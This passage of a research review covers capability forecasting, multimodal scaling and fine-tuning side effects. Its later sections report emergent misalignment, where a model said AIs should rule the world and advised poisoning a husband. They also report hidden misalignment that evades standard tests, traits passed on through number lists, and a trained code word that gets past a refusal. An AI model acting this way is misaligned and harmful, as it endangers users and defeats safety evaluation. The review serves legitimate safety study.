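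The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe but increasing amounts of computation, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The Delphi model trained with 10^23 FLOPs scored 25.9%. A hinted law fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs predicted this score to within 3 percentage points. A standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low after van Adrichem and colleagues added models trained with up to 10^22 FLOPs. For Qwen2.5, the standard curve had predicted too high a score, as one might expect when so little constrains the curve.

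The average of the truncation and masking forecasts was more accurate than the standard curve on the largest model in 17 of 19 cases. Across Delphi and several families of finished models, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. These comparisons also included AIME (a mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard questions).

Small models can't always make good use of hints. Under truncation, Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs got at most 12% right even when they were given the whole solution. For this series, van Adrichem and colleagues also tried a stronger form of help called logit mixing. A more capable "teacher" model is given the solution, and before each token its scores for the possible next tokens are multiplied by H and added to the small model's own. With this method, forecasts from nine different sets of small models were off by 3.3 points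 on average. The worst forecast, from models with 0.03% of the target's computation, was off by 6.6 points.

That accuracy depended on repeated runs. With only the original random seed at each size, the average error rose to 10.2 points. The target had just one run, so its 25.9% may be partly due to luck.

Logit mixing can also mislead. In the Qwen2.5 family, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones at the same hint level, because the teacher more often determined the output when a model's own preferences were weaker. Rescaling the teacher's preferences mostly removed the problem, but van Adrichem and colleagues chose that correction after seeing the results and tested it only on AIME.

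All these tests were retrospective. Delphi was the only one of the five families designed as a scaling series. The others are released models that may differ in more than size, and van Adrichem and colleagues can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from any such differences.

The need for worked solutions is a more basic limit. GSM8K includes them, but for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam the researchers had frontier models write them. They dropped exam questions for which they could not generate a correct solution, and after this and other filters, 176 of the exam's 2,500 questions remained. A stronger model had therefore already solved every AIME and exam problem in the study. A company forecasting a model more capable than any existing one would have to find solutions elsewhere, and van Adrichem and colleagues expect suitable tests to become harder to build.

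### Fine-tuning, proxies and upper limits

The number of fine-tuning examples can take the place of the hint level. As van Adrichem and colleagues describe it, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) trains each model in a family on varying amounts of data for the task, fits a law to the amount, and uses it to forecast results for a model that has had no examples. The model doesn't need to follow a partial solution, but every point on the curve requires further training.

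An option that takes less computation is to use a proxy metric, a continuous measure that changes while accuracy is still at zero. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs with Proxy Metrics* (Patel and colleagues, 2026) is one example. A common proxy is the probability that a model assigns to a correct solution. The forecaster predicts the proxy from the amount of computation, then predicts accuracy from the proxy.

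This method can fail at the second step. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried it on Delphi using only small models, and it predicted a score of about zero at every size, an error of 16 to 24 points. The proxy improved smoothly, but the data from the small models didn't show what accuracy to expect at better proxy values. Adding 11 stronger models from outside the series filled that gap. Even then, small errors in the predicted proxy could lead to large errors in predicted accuracy, because the target model was close to the steepest part of the curve relating the two.

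Proxies can also rank models wrongly. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on the part of Humanity's Last Exam used in the study, and ranked them by the probability each model gave to reference solutions. The agreement with the true order was −0.05, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For a similar set of seven models on AIME, the agreement was 0.33.

Prescriptive scaling, a method proposed in 2026, estimates the score a developer could expect from a very well-made model with a given computing budget. Researchers collect scores from thousands of models and fit a curve near the top of the range at each level of computation. The curve is a useful target, but a particular model may fall well short of it, and better training methods raise the whole curve.

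### Comparing models built in different ways

Computation is a useful measure for comparing models within a series like Delphi because nearly everything else stays the same. It is less useful for comparing models built differently. For example, PaLM with 62 billion weights could do some tasks that GPT-3 could not, although it was trained with less computation. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOPs, and often considerably less. If developers keep improving their models within such a limit, a forecast based on computation alone will miss the improvement.

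Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, at least those made in pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that developers apply next, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

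The gap between pretraining loss and capability can be large. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists scores on a general capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149. According to the summary, each company measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes can be compared between companies, not the values.

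Even the slope of a loss trend can change without warning. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The amount of test data was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend may be a product of the measurement, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the bend is real, extrapolating from three years of steady data would have given a poor forecast for the fourth.

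### Behaviour that nobody has tested for

Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, as saying in response to OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is slightly overstated, since OpenAI did predict GPT-4's pass rates on most of HumanEval, but someone had to write the HumanEval problems first. For every successful forecast of an ability described here, researchers chose a task, defined success and measured smaller models on it.

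A model can do an unlimited number of things that no test covers, and an accurate forecast of its GSM8K score gives no information about them. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints might one day help developers study unwanted behaviour, such as collusion between agents or reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. But to measure how close a small model was to colluding, someone would first have to think of a way for agents to collude and write out part of it as the hint.

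## Experiments that combine text, images, sound and action

Researchers fitted most of the scaling laws behind these forecasts to text alone. When a network also learns from images, sound or movement, the modalities compete for the same weights, but learning from one may also help with another. The result can be forecast only if both effects are regular. None of the systems in these experiments changes itself while in use, so the experiments test only the effect of combining modalities.

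### Competition and synergy

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) converted every kind of data into tokens so that one transformer could learn to predict all of it. They represented each image as 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, and speech as a string of sound units from a vocabulary of 2,000. They ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including code and molecules written as strings of symbols.

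Two modalities are said to compete if one model trained on both does worse than two separate models, each the same size as the joint model and trained on one modality. If the joint model does better, there is synergy. The comparison is fair in terms of computation, since training the joint model takes as much as training the two separate models together, but the joint model has only half their combined weights.

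Their formula for the joint model's loss is

L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − G + A/N^a + B/(D₁ + D₂)^b

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the two separate models, and G is the largest reduction in loss that can come from training on both modalities together. The last two terms are the loss added by competition between the modalities, which shrinks as the number of weights (N) and the number of tokens (D₁ + D₂) grow. The constants differ for each pair of modalities. The competition barrier is the point at which the added loss equals G.

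Suppose G is 0.10, and competition raises the loss by 0.16 in a small model, 0.10 in a medium one and 0.07 in a large one. Overall, joint training then raises the loss by 0.06 in the small model, makes no difference in the medium one, and lowers it by 0.03 in the large one. The change is gradual, but a developer who checks only whether joint training helps will see the answer switch from no to yes.

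For speech and text, Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to 6.7 billion weights. It implied that reaching the barrier would take the least compute with a model of 28.35 billion weights trained on 45.12 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 30 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. The formula had therefore forecast a change that small models had not shown. However, the test covered only one pair of modalities. The next-smaller model in it had 2.7 billion weights, so the result does not show exactly where the barrier lies.

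The average loss again did not show how uneven progress was. In one model with 2.7 billion weights, trained on both speech and text, the loss on speech stopped improving for about 15,000 steps. Such plateaus were less common in larger models.

### A law for three modalities

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to text, images and sound. The researchers trained 268 models with between 457 million and 8.3 billion weights, on up to 150 billion tokens. The models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the network's weights.

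Their law keeps the form of the Chinchilla formula for each modality but replaces the number of weights and the number of tokens with "effective" numbers:

effective weights = N × e^(c(1 − h))

effective tokens = U × R × e^(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂)

Here h is the modality's share of the training tokens, and c measures how much capacity it loses to the others. U is the number of distinct tokens in the modality. R allows for repetition and equals 1 if the model sees each token once. The other two modalities have shares h₁ and h₂, and v₁ and v₂ are positive if those modalities help and negative if they interfere.

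One of the mixtures in the experiments had 100 billion tokens of text, 25 billion of images and 25 billion of sound. With the fitted constants and no repetition, the formulas give:

| Modality | Actual tokens | Effective tokens | Effective share of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 billion | 93 billion | 86% |
| Images | 25 billion | 17 billion | 49% |
| Sound | 25 billion | 20 billion | 21% |

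For sound, a joint model with 8.3 billion weights is equivalent to a sound-only model with about 1.7 billion. Repeating data makes up for little of this difference. Repeating the same images, however many times, is equivalent to at most about two passes over fresh images, and for sound the limit is about 2.8 passes.

The interference is uneven, with a coefficient of −0.795 for the effect of images on sound and −0.102 for the effect of text on sound. The coefficients for sound's effects on text and images are small and positive, but Khandelwal and colleagues treat them as zero because they were so unstable when the law was refitted. Adding sound still counts against text, because the capacity term applies a penalty to text for every image or sound token.

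The evidence for the interference coefficients is also weaker than for the capacity ones. Removing all of them barely changed the average fit and raised the worst error from 2.16% to 2.61%. They can also hide opposite effects. When the researchers separated image understanding from image generation, they found that text helped with understanding but interfered with generation.

Khandelwal and colleagues tested the law on three runs that they had not used to fit it. One was a larger model trained from scratch. In the other two, they took a model trained only on text and continued training it on a mixture. The table shows how far each predicted loss was above or below the measured one:

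| Held-out run | Text | Images | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion weights, from scratch, 92.5% text | +2.5% | −0.1% | −2.1% |
| 8.3 billion weights, further training on 80% text | −1.0% | +1.7% | −0.1% |
| 8.3 billion weights, further training on 20% text | −6.7% | +0.1% | −0.1% |

Eight of the nine predictions are within 2.6%. However, percentages of the total loss make the errors look smaller, because much of that loss would remain for any model. In the run from scratch, the error for text was about 12% of the part of the loss that training can reduce.

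The prediction was far off only for the run in which text made up just a fifth of the further training. Text loss rose sharply in both continued runs when images and sound were added. It settled again in the run with plenty of text, but in the other it ended at 2.78 instead of the predicted 2.60. The law depends on the number of tokens a model has seen but not on their order, so it cannot represent a model losing part of what it learned earlier. Khandelwal and colleagues expect longer training would have brought the loss back towards the prediction.

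In the largest fitted model, text and image tokens went to almost the same experts in the same proportions. The modalities therefore seem to compete inside shared weights, even though the design allowed them to use separate experts.

### Abilities that need matched pairs

A network's loss on each modality can change smoothly even when its ability to combine two modalities changes suddenly. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) built a task to isolate this effect. Each complete example contained an image of four digits and a recording of four spoken digits, and the network had to give four answers. One answer depended only on the image, one depended only on the recording, and one could be found in either. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of an image digit and a spoken digit, so neither the image nor the recording alone gave any information about it.

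They kept the number of images and recordings fixed and varied how many came as matched pairs. Unmatched examples helped with the first three answers but never with the sum. The loss on the sum did not fall below the level of guessing until the network had seen at least about 2,900 distinct pairs enough times. Loss changes continuously, so the scoring rule did not cause the delay.

In another task, a pretrained model with 210 million weights judged whether a sentence about two photographs was true. The amount of paired data it needed to do better than guessing varied between runs, with a median of 2,552 pairs. The fitted distribution implies that about one run in six would do better than guessing with 1,000 pairs, and about five in six with 6,500. This resembles the split between successful and failed runs that Zhao and colleagues found in small transformers, though here more paired data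 raises the chance of success.

A third task, answering questions about pictures, showed no such delay. In that task, the wording of the question often gives away much of the answer. So a developer who knows that a task requires both modalities can predict that unmatched data will not be enough, but still has to run experiments to find out how many matched pairs are needed. The models tested were small classifiers, and a large generative model might have a different threshold or none.

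### Robots that learn from human video

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied whether a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements could learn a task from video of people doing it. Human hands look and move differently from robot grippers, and earlier methods often needed engineers to match the two manually.

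People wearing a head camera and two wrist cameras recorded 14 hours of four household tasks. Software tracked their hands and expressed the movements in roughly the same form as a robot arm's. The researchers then fine-tuned a model called π0.5 on equal parts human data and robot data from the most similar task. Each test included something that only the human recordings had shown:

| Task | Shown only in human video | Robot data only | Robot data and human video |
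|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | An unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | An unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two scores are success rates, and the others reflect how many objects the robot placed correctly. Without the human recordings, the robot could pick up eggs, but it put them in the two cartons at random.

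To find out what made this possible, Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment from six starting points. The first had no robot pretraining. The next four were pretrained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, and the last was also pretrained on data from other kinds of robot. From each starting point they trained one model with human video and one without, and measured the benefit of the video as the difference between the two scores.

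Human video gave no benefit at 0% or 25%, and clear benefits at 75% and above. On the dresser task, it also gave no benefit at 50% and may have done harm. On egg sorting, more diverse pretraining hardly improved the robot-only model but sharply improved the model that also had human video.

Kareer and colleagues call this ability emergent, but they varied the pretraining data rather than the size of the model. Six starting points are too few to tell a threshold from a steep slope. Removing combinations of scene and task presumably also removed data, so quantity may matter as much as diversity. The researchers had expected something similar because only larger language models had benefited from varied instructions, but they had no forecast of how much diversity the robot would need.

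Their explanation is that diverse pretraining leads the network to represent human and robot actions in the same way. When they plotted the network's internal activity in two dimensions, the human and robot data formed separate clusters after little pretraining and overlapped after diverse pretraining. The overlap and the benefit rose together, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Testing whether the overlap causes the benefit would require changing the overlap directly and checking whether the robot still learned.

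A later study, *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), gives reason to doubt that overlap is always necessary. The researchers kept the robot data fixed and increased the human data from 1% to 100% of a roughly 1,850-hour collection. They compared a model that predicts only actions with one that also predicts how the video will continue. As the human data increased, both models got better at predicting robot movements. The internal features for humans and robots moved closer together in the action-only model, but did not consistently do so in the video-predicting model.

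The improvement was gradual and limited to some kinds of movement. On recordings from a real robot, the error in predicting the position of the wrist fell by 20.2% for the action-only model and 18.8% for the other. Errors for the fingers did not fall consistently. The two models' success rates in simulated kitchens rose from 38.3% to 43.8% and from 39.6% to 45.4%. With 240 trials per model, each rise is only 13 or 14 extra successes, and either one alone could be due to chance.

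Yuan and colleagues varied the amount of human data, not the diversity of robot pretraining, so they did not retest the threshold Kareer and colleagues reported. But their results make it less likely that human video helps a robot equally with every part of a task. A robot may learn from human video where to move its hand but not how to grip.

### Video generators used as problem solvers

Google's Veo 3 generates videos from a prompt. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), researchers used it to solve visual problems by asking for a video in which the solution appears. "Zero-shot" means they gave the model no extra training for the problem. They judged each attempt by what happened in the resulting eight-second clip. They ran the same tests on Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, to see how fast such abilities were improving.

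In Veo, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the video generator receives it, so the language model might have worked out the answer and described it to the generator. To check this, the researchers gave key tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, and found that it could not solve them reliably alone. The video generator therefore probably contributed something, but it and the prompt rewriter may have solved the problems together.

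Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, tested Veo 3 more sceptically. It did well at keeping a scene spatially consistent for a short time and at moving objects plausibly from one moment to the next. It was much weaker on long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic, and they concluded that it was not yet reliable as a reasoner by itself. Both studies concern a 2025 model, so they don't show the limits of current video generators.

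The two assessments are compatible. A model trained to continue videos needs to learn how objects usually move, and it can solve some visual problems with little more than that knowledge. A single impressive clip is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to reason. Neither study recorded a forecast of which problems Veo 3 would solve, so the results cannot show how predictable its abilities were.

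### Pictures that a model cannot put into words

Joint training can also leave unexpected gaps. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them in writing. They got around copyright refusals by asking the model to show how each poster would look on their wall. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist, and the descriptions failed 45%.

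ChatGPT-5 drew the poster for the second Harry Potter film almost perfectly, but its written description of the poster gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy, who are not on it. Across the nine films, fabrications this serious occurred only in the written descriptions.

The checklist somewhat exaggerates the difference. It included things that should be absent, such as Snape, which the researchers took from mistakes the model had already made, almost all of them in writing. In the one grading run for which they list every count, the descriptions failed 63 of 143 requirements and the drawings failed 6. Without the items that should be absent, the descriptions failed 43 of 122 (35%) and the drawings still failed 6 (5%). When ChatGPT offered several drawings, the researchers kept the most accurate one, which also favoured the drawings. These choices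 are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

A more basic problem is that OpenAI has not disclosed how ChatGPT-5 produces images. If the model passes the work to a separate image generator, the result is only weak evidence about unified models. Aerni and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on two open models that handle text and images together, Janus-Pro with 7 billion weights and Harmon with 1.5 billion.

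The researchers created 600 synthetic portraits, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five options for accessories, and gave each face a made-up name. They then fine-tuned the models to draw the right face when given a name. This training changed only the language part of each network, so anything a model learned about a face had to be stored there.

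Both models learned to draw the faces accurately. When asked multiple-choice questions about the same people, such as the colour of someone's eyes, they were right only about a third as often as in their drawings, barely better than the roughly 20% expected from guessing. The result was similar across three random seeds.

In another experiment, Aerni and colleagues invented words for shapes, colours, patterns and positions, and trained the models on 80% of the possible combinations. The models could also draw combinations they had never seen, so they had learned how each word should affect a picture rather than just memorising whole pictures. They still did poorly when asked what the words meant. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right position in about 97% of its drawings, but did worse than guessing when asked which position a word referred to.

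Aerni and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training data. A web page is more likely to follow a film's title with its poster than with a detailed description of it, so a model is trained far more on going from title to picture than from title to words. Similarly, text-only models that learn that A is B often cannot answer when asked what B is. Telling ChatGPT-5 to visualise the poster before describing it did not remove the gap.

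The gap may matter for safety. The researchers taught Janus-Pro to draw feet in response to the obscure phrase "secondary balance units", then trained it on text to refuse requests for pictures of feet. It refused 89% of requests that used ordinary words but only 24% of those that used the obscure phrase. A filter that covers only known words might miss a code word in a text-only model too, so the experiment doesn't show that combining modalities created the weakness. It does show that a model trained to refuse to draw something may still be able to draw it.

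### GPT-4o and the user's voice

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports the clearest surprise from a deployed system. GPT-4o processes text, images and sound in one network, and it can answer speech with speech. During testing before release, it occasionally began speaking in a voice like the user's without being asked. In a published recording, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues its sentence in a voice similar to the tester's.

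OpenAI had already built a system that could copy a voice from a short sample, but GPT-4o unexpectedly did so without being prompted. One plausible explanation is that a model trained to continue recordings of conversations sometimes continues with the wrong speaker, much as a language model can write the user's next line as well as its own. No published experiment on GPT-4o has tested this explanation.

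This is a case report that calls the events "rare" without giving a rate to compare with other models. OpenAI responded by training GPT-4o to use a few approved voices and adding a separate program that ends the conversation if the voice changes. In internal tests, this program caught every meaningful change. The program can prevent the behaviour from reaching users even if nobody knows what inside the network causes it.

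Other behaviour carried over between modalities as the developers had hoped. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers to 99% of a set of written requests, and to about 100% when OpenAI converted them to speech. The models in the portrait experiment could not turn what they had learned about pictures into words. Refusals may carry over more easily between writing and speech because both express the same sentences.

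### Whether joint training was the cause

Only a comparison with matched separate models can show whether joint training caused an unexpected result. Aghajanyan and colleagues made this comparison for loss. *Beyond Structural Unification* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for abilities, in which researchers choose the abilities and the largest acceptable decline in each beforehand. A unified model would pass if it did at least as well on average as specialised models and no ability declined by more than its limit.

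Luo and colleagues argue that sharing weights does not guarantee sharing abilities. For example, fine-tuning a unified model called TokenFlow cut its score on an image-generation test from 71.29 to 22.16. But they acknowledge that the models they discuss differ in their data and starting weights, so such examples do not show that sharing weights caused the poor results.

Joint training exposed the gap between drawing and describing but did not close it. There is no evidence that joint training created the gap. If an image generator had memorised a poster, nobody would expect that to help a separate language model describe it. The gap is surprising only because people expect knowledge to transfer between tasks that share weights.

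The robot experiment supports broader pretraining on robot data as a cause. All six starting points already combined vision and language, so the comparison cannot show whether that combination was also necessary. The evidence on Veo 3 is weaker because there is no matched model trained on video without text. The spike in text loss followed directly from the switch to images and sound, but networks can also forget when they switch from one kind of text to another, so the new modalities may have mattered only because they differed from the earlier training data.

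The most likely cause of GPT-4o's imitation of the tester is that the same network received the voice and produced the spoken reply. An older kind of voice assistant converts speech to text, writes a reply and reads it aloud in a fixed voice. It could not have imitated the tester, because the transcript contains no information about how the user sounds. Training on images or written text may have had nothing to do with the imitation, and a model that handled only sound might have made the same mistake.

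## Fine-tuning experiments with unexpected side effects

In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers compare a model before and after a small, known addition to its training, so they can usually tell which data caused a surprise. The best-known surprise is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. "Misaligned" means at odds with human values or intentions. "Emergent" here means unforeseen, rather than found only in large models, although size does matter.

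*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gives a strict definition. The fine-tuning must increase misaligned behaviour on prompts outside the training subject, the bad content must also fall outside that subject, and the change must be more than a loss of ability. A model that learns to put security flaws in some programs and then puts them in all its programs does not qualify.

### Training on insecure code

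Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in February 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025). The data did not identify the flaws.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AIs should rule the world, and it advised a user who was tired of their husband to poison him. On eight questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley's group chose those questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed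 in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is a fairer estimate of how often the model misbehaved.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two other datasets that Betley's group made as controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither control caused broad misalignment in the original tests. Because the second control contains the same flawed code as the main dataset, the effect must depend on whether the user wanted the flaws as well as on the code itself.

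The result for the teaching dataset depended partly on how researchers tested the models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on that dataset and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they added wording to the questions that resembled the training requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

Mixing in harmless data hid the problem in a similar way. After training on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code. A developer who tested the model only with the standard questions would have concluded that the mixture was safe.

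### Differences between models

The effect varied greatly between models. According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and the smaller GPT-4o mini gave none unless the prompt asked for code.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 unfinished sentences. The secure-code copies controlled for any harm that comes from fine-tuning on code in general. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only the two largest instruction-trained ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed.

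The effect was more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between severity and size, so emergent misalignment may also be emergent in the size-based sense. However, any size threshold depends on the fine-tuning data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned. This may be partly because their test included questions about human safety, a subject close to medical advice.

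The misalignment also tended to appear late in training. At the last saved copy before it became detectable, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. Stopping there avoids most of the measured harm, but it may leave hidden misalignment of the kind Dubiński and colleagues found. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped Qwen3-235B adversarial prompts, it behaved much like the fully trained version.

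Even for a single model, the effect of fine-tuning can depend on how far pretraining has progressed. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pretraining went on.

### An accident and a survey

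Betley called the discovery "totally accidental". His group had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe habits they have learned. Quanta Magazine reports that when the researchers asked one of these models to rate itself out of 100, it gave its code 15 for security and itself 40 for alignment. They then checked whether the low alignment score was justified. The model refused to give them a recipe for napalm but gave malicious answers to harmless questions about its wishes or what to do when bored.

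After the announcement, many people on social media said they would have expected the result. Betley's group had prepared for this by surveying researchers before publication. The blog essay *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes an account of the survey by Owain Evans, who founded the group's organisation, Truthful AI. Researchers who did not know the results read a long list of possible outcomes, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

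Evans gave no figures in that account, so it does not show how much the researchers disagreed or how they rated the invented outcomes. The respondents also had an easier task than real forecasters, because they did not have to think of the outcome themselves. Still, the survey is better evidence than anyone's memory of what they expected.

### Traits passed on through numbers

A dataset can have side effects even if a person reading it would find nothing wrong. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that never mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

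1. A system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal and count how often it mentions cats.

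Cloud and colleagues found that students reliably picked up the teacher's preference in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. In an open Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, the effect appeared for only four animals. The effect generally required the teacher and the student to start from the same model.

Cloud and colleagues explain this requirement with a theorem. Suppose that both models start with the same weights, and that training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be the table of numbers showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by about

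ηJᵀJd

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher did, multiply the two changes together:

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

The right-hand side is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it cannot be negative. This means that copying the teacher never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the training examples are about. If that change made the teacher prefer cats, copying its numbers can push the student towards the same preference. The guarantee disappears if the models start with different weights, because the same change to the weights may then have a different effect.

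The theorem covers a single small step and gives the direction of the change, not its size. It also does not apply directly to a teacher that gets its preference from a prompt, because that teacher's weights are the same as the student's.

The size of the effect depends heavily on details of the training. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights fixed and adds a correction built from two much smaller tables of numbers. A setting called the rank limits how complex this correction can be. The original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After being trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead.

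The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. When the researchers trained with this prompt and tested without it, at most 13.1% of answers mentioned wolves. In tests on cats and eagles, applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, while applying it everywhere except at that word removed it.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. This is reasonable for animal preferences in the open models they tested, but it may not explain the stronger results in GPT models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

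### Personas, inhibitions and ordinary generalisation

Emergent misalignment has several competing explanations. OpenAI researchers suggested in 2025 that a model learns many personas from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious one. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that the fine-tuning weakens the model's inhibitions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the replicated model said it would make kindness mandatory. Weaker inhibitions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Betley's group found that models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code models did.

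*Emergent Misalignment* suggests that training rewards malice in one area while nothing in the data rewards good behaviour elsewhere. It also reports that the effect occurs in models that have not yet been trained on human preferences, so it cannot simply be a reversal of that training.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that no special explanation is needed, because a model generalises from harmful data as it does from any other data, most strongly to prompts that resemble its training data. They tested this on 12 combinations of model and dataset, using insecure code and bad advice about medicine, money and extreme sports.

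Before the harmful fine-tuning, they ran each model on the training prompts and recorded its internal activity at the last token of each prompt. They averaged these records into a single list of numbers, v. For each of 822 test prompts they recorded a similar list, u, and calculated its distance from the training data as

1 − (u · v)/(|u||v|)

This distance is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. After the fine-tuning, another model scored each answer from 0 for harmless to 100 for evil. Answers to prompts closer to the training data tended to be more harmful, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and score. Before the fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

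The correlation across individual prompts is probably much weaker than −0.73. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged them in groups of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes much of the random variation. If the relation is linear with random noise, a correlation of only about −0.23 across individual prompts would produce −0.73 across averages of 20, and distance would explain about 5% of the variation between prompts. For each network, they also reported the layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed a similar pattern.

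Presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. This fits the theory, since most of the test questions looked more like requests for advice than programming tasks.

Distance did not predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the score by more than 50 points, but the correlation with distance was between −0.06 and −0.12. A formula that Li and colleagues fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but it is not available until the harmful training is over.

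They also argue against the persona explanation. When they simply told models to be evil, distance had no consistent relation to how harmful the answers were. This counts against a persona that takes over completely, but a model could also adopt a malicious persona more readily in some contexts than in others. The hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found looks much like this context-dependent persona.

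### Scores predicted from earlier activity

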